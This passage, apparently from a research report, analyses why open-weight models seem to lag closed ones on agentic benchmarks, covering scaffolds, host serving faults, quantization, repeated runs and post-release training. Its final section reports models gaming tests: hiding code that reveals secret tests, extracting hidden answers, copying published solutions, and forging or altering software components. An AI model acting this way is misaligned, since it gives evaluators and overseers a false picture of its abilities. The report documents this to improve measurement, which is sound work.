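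Some benchmarks also favor closed models through their choice of scaffold. *InferenceBench* (2026) ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, but Z.ai's GLM-5 in the general-purpose OpenCode. In the main results of *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, most closed models ran in their developers' tools and the open ones in mini-swe-agent. The survey estimates that developers' own scaffolds raise scores by 2 to 4 points over the best open-source ones. At scores around 75%, where a point counts for more than it does near 50%, that is roughly three to seven weeks of lag. The disadvantage was smaller for Kimi K3, which gained only 0.2 points when Dan and colleagues moved it to its best scaffold.

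### A change of testing software

Closed reference models are usually older than the open model they match, so testers ran them with older tools. If tools have improved since then, the open model benefits from better ones and its lag looks shorter than it is.

METR switched its testing software from Vivaria to Inspect in January 2026 and ran five closed models on the same tasks in both.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Equivalent in days, D = 131 |
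|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +10 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −13 |

Three of the five horizons fell, so the newer software did not generally improve results. METR found significant differences in task scores only for GPT-4o and o3, which did better in Vivaria, and attributed them to the scaffold and prompts. The other differences may be noise between runs. The median shift was still 35 days with the same model, the same tasks and no attempt to change the elicitation, so a one-month difference between two models is no larger than the shift seen when only the software changed.

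### How a host can lower an open model's score

Testers normally access a closed model through its developer's service, but they often access an open model through another company's servers. Mistakes on those servers lower only the open model's score, which makes the lag look longer.

A server does three things for each action an agent takes. First it turns the instructions, the list of tools and the earlier results into one long text, using a pattern called the chat template. Then it runs the model, which continues that text. Finally, a program called a parser looks for a tool call in the model's output and passes it to the scaffold. An error at any of these steps can make the action fail, even if the model is capable of choosing the right one.

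vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when a tester ran Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. On 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls. The tester's server produced 218. The post traces the loss to three faults:

- vLLM left out the marker that tells Kimi to begin its answer, so the model carried on with plain text.
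- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM changed its format, and the template then printed a piece of computer code into the conversation.
- The parser expected every tool call to have a label such as "functions.search:2". If Kimi wrote "search:2", the parser crashed and threw away the whole call.

Fixing the first two faults also made the third rarer, and the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 according to the post's table, or 971 according to its text. About a quarter of Kimi's attempted calls still failed, partly because the model called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents such calls by restricting what the model can write, and it also corrects old labels before Kimi sees them. Some of Kimi's reliability with tools therefore came from software that Moonshot ran around the model, not from the downloadable weights.

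Small faults matter more on long tasks. An open model with a true horizon of 58 minutes might need 50 actions for a task of that length. If a serving fault ruined the run once in every 200 actions (these rates are invented), about 22% of runs at that length would fail because of the server. The measured horizon would fall to about 38 minutes, adding about 80 days to the lag by trend conversion at D = 131. With Kimi's release date, the first-crossing lag would rise from 6.7 months to 11.0.

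A serving fault can also look like a weakness in the model. METR saw DeepSeek-R1 invent the results of tools it had not called, and suspected that too little training was the cause. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports the same symptom in a pre-release version of an open model, where a wrong server setting let the model keep writing after a complete tool call, so it made up the result. This doesn't show that METR's host had the same fault, but a transcript alone may not be enough to tell which explanation is right.

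### Differences between hosts

Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosts and found that every model's results varied by host. Some hosts returned errors or empty answers, and others cut answers off before the promised limit. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss-120b from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosts, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Hosts were also noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, then a new model, than older ones such as Qwen3, so hosting problems are most likely to affect tests run soon after an open model's release.

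The format in which a tester sends requests can also change the score. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service test, between MiniMax's own interface and the common one that most hosts offer. OpenAI's figure for a similar comparison was at most 3% on SWE-bench Verified. Both figures come from the developers, and they were measured on different tests.

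Many hosts also use quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and money. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that ran gpt-oss-120b. The six that used 8-bit numbers or carried a "Turbo" label scored 5.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 9.0 lower on AIME-25 than the full-precision reference. Both are mathematics tests that involve no agentic work, so the loss on long agentic tasks could be larger or smaller. Engineers who tested Apertus found that 8-bit numbers caused almost no loss, which suggests that the effect depends on how a host quantizes the model.

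Low precision doesn't always mean that a host has degraded a model. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking to work in a 4-bit format and released it that way (Artificial Analysis, 2025), so a host that runs it at 4 bits is running the original model.

Testers can compare a host's output with a reference copy of the model, but a mismatch is hard to interpret. *DiFR* (2025) compares them token by token and warns that a high mismatch score may come from heavy quantization or from a harmless difference in the chat template. A host can also pass one check and fail another. *Token Arena* used Cerebras as its most faithful source for gpt-oss-120b, but Epoch AI had found Cerebras's limit on answer length too low to test that model properly on science questions. Hosts also change over time, which *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists among the things a comparison of hosts should track.

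In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot AI says that Kimi K2 performs inconsistently across hosts and offers a public test of tool calling. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with Kimi K2.6, it calls the gap between its own service and others widespread. Moonshot sells access to its models, so it gains when users distrust other hosts, but results from vLLM and Epoch AI support its claims.

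Moonshot traced many of the odd scores to wrong settings rather than bad servers. Its own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 when Kimi reasons and checks that the scaffold returns the model's earlier reasoning to it. AgencyBench ran every model at a temperature of 0.7. METR found that R1 did better when its earlier reasoning was removed from the conversation, so removing it can help one open model and hurt another.

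METR tested Kimi K2 Thinking on Novita's servers and published the result 13 days after the model's release. Hosting faults are most common soon after a release, but METR looks for a host with correct output before it runs a test, so its figure may be sound. CAISI uses a more reliable method, running downloaded weights on its own servers after checking them against the developer's scores. Moonshot's full set of host checks takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers, far less than the week or two METR needs to measure a time horizon.

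### Larger budgets and repeated runs

If an open model costs a tenth as much as a closed one, the same money buys ten times the tokens or ten attempts. Whether this closes the gap depends on why the model fails.

More tokens in a single run seem to help little once the budget is generous. METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. Among the open models that Dan and colleagues tested, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much output as the median successful one, so a higher limit would mostly have made the failed runs longer.

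The effect of a time limit also depends on the speed of the server. Kimi K2 Thinking took 1.2 hours per scenario on AgencyBench, twice as long as GPT-5.2. Vats and Golev stopped every run after 15 minutes, and MiniMax M2.5 in OpenCode ran out of time on 10 of its 50 tasks.

Repeated runs look more promising. In *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, louismegatron argued that Chinese models could match the best American ones on METR's tasks "by simply running twice", and still cost less. The calculation treats each run as an independent draw. If a model succeeds with probability p, at least one of n runs succeeds with probability

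1 − (1 − p)^n

Two independent runs raise a 50% chance of success to a 75% chance of at least one success. On METR's curve with Kimi's slope, a second run lengthens Kimi's 50% horizon from 58 minutes to about 157. That is longer than GPT-5's 138 minutes, so Kimi would have had no lag behind GPT-5 at release. Kimi would need four runs to match Claude Opus 4.5's 289 minutes, and louismegatron also found that two runs weren't enough to match Opus 4.5.

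A commenter objected that real runs are not independent in this way, and that the same calculation would make the American models look much stronger too. METR's own data support the first objection, since GPT-5's results near its horizon split into rough thirds: always solved, mixed and never solved. If the mixed tasks are even chances, one run succeeds on

1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 50%

of tasks, and at least one of two runs succeeds on

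1/3 + (1/3 × 3/4) = 58%.

More runs could not raise the success rate above 67%, because the remaining third of tasks would fail every time. If Kimi's results near its own horizon had the same mix, a second run would lengthen the horizon by a factor of only about 1.5, to 85 minutes. The lag by trend conversion would then shrink by 72 days at D = 131, compared with 188 days if runs were independent. The first-crossing lag would still be 6.7 months.

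After the objection, louismegatron charted the results for individual tasks and called the method flawed, because more attempts would not help on the long tasks that Kimi almost always failed. On tasks that both sides could do, louismegatron still expected repeated runs to help.

A second attempt raises the success rate only if someone can tell which attempt worked. Let c be the chance of choosing the correct run when exactly one of the two is correct. If each run independently has a 50% chance of success, the final success rate is 25% + 50% × c. A perfect checker gives 75%, a checker that is right four times in five gives 65%, and choosing at random gives 50%, the same as a single run. With METR's mix of tasks, the four-in-five checker raises the rate only from 50% to 55%. Many software tasks come with tests that can check the result, but much other work doesn't.

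The scaffold affects how easily a user can tell that a run has failed. In Vats and Golev's study, OpenHands submitted plausible but wrong solutions on 14 of 100 runs, while Goose and OpenCode never did. When those two failed, they stopped or ran out of time, so the failure was visible to the user.

Closed models also benefit from extra attempts. AgencyBench had a simulated user point out what was wrong and then let the model try again. A second round of this feedback raised GPT-5.2's pass rate from 28.1% to 53.1% and Kimi K2 Thinking's from 6.3% to 25.0%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 9.4%. On average, the five closed models gained 14 points and the four open ones gained 9, so the gap grew when both groups had the same number of attempts. The argument for running open models repeatedly therefore depends on their lower price.

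### Training after release

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, either on records of successful agent runs or through reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. Outsiders can build new scaffolds for a closed model, but its developer controls any change to the weights. An open model's first test score is therefore best read as a lower bound on the performance people will eventually get from it, although luck or test questions in the training data can still make an individual score too high.

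There is little direct evidence of how large such gains are. METR expected that training R1 to work as an agent would improve it, but did not test this. The closest measurements are of DeepSeek's own updates. DeepSeek-V3-0324 had a horizon 26% longer than V3's, and R1-0528 had one 20% longer than R1's. At D = 131, those gains correspond to 44 and 34 days. Both gains are well within METR's margin of error. An outsider would also have had fewer resources than DeepSeek.

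The frontier also moves while the training goes on. If an improved version appears T days after the original and multiplies its horizon by f, then

new lag = old lag + T − D × log2(f)

V3's update took 88 days and R1's took 128, so by this measure each new version was further behind than the original had been at release. Someone who spends 90 days on further training would have to lengthen the model's horizon by 61% to keep the lag constant. Later training can therefore make an open model considerably more capable without bringing it closer to the newest closed models. The gain in capability matters more to anyone worried about a specific dangerous ability, because their concern is when freely available weights reach a fixed level.

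Repairs to serving software also count as improvements after release. Kimi K2 became far better at calling tools on vLLM after Moonshot and vLLM's developers fixed the chat template, without any further training.

### When a model cheats on the test

The largest effect of any testing decision was on a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reported in June that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in ReAct. In some intermediate submissions, Sol hid code that revealed the task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's horizon in three ways.

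| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Added lag for an open model, D = 131 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | none |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 11.4 months |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given | at least 19.7 months |

The last column uses Sol as the reference for trend conversion and starts from METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure. The choice of rule changes the lag by more than a year and a half, far more than any scaffold does in the studies above. METR considers none of the three horizons robust. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the two higher horizons are far beyond the 16 hours the suite can measure reliably.

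The standard rule may also understate Sol's horizon, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR thinks that prompts and task wording influence how often models cheat, so a different scaffold could change a model's measured horizon just by changing how often it cheats. First crossing avoids most of this problem for an open model with a horizon of a few hours, as it does with the suite's 16-hour limit.

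Cheating distorts simpler tests as well. While preparing *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The loss of 114 out of 731 tasks is about 16 percentage points, twice the largest scaffold effect in their study.

Both open and closed models cheated. Inkling, an open model, and Claude Opus 5 each forged a missing software component, and Gemini altered stored components. These solutions all passed when the researchers graded them on the machine the agent had used, but failed on a clean copy. For the scaffold comparison, Dan and colleagues graded each run only on the machine the agent had used, so some of those successes may not be genuine.
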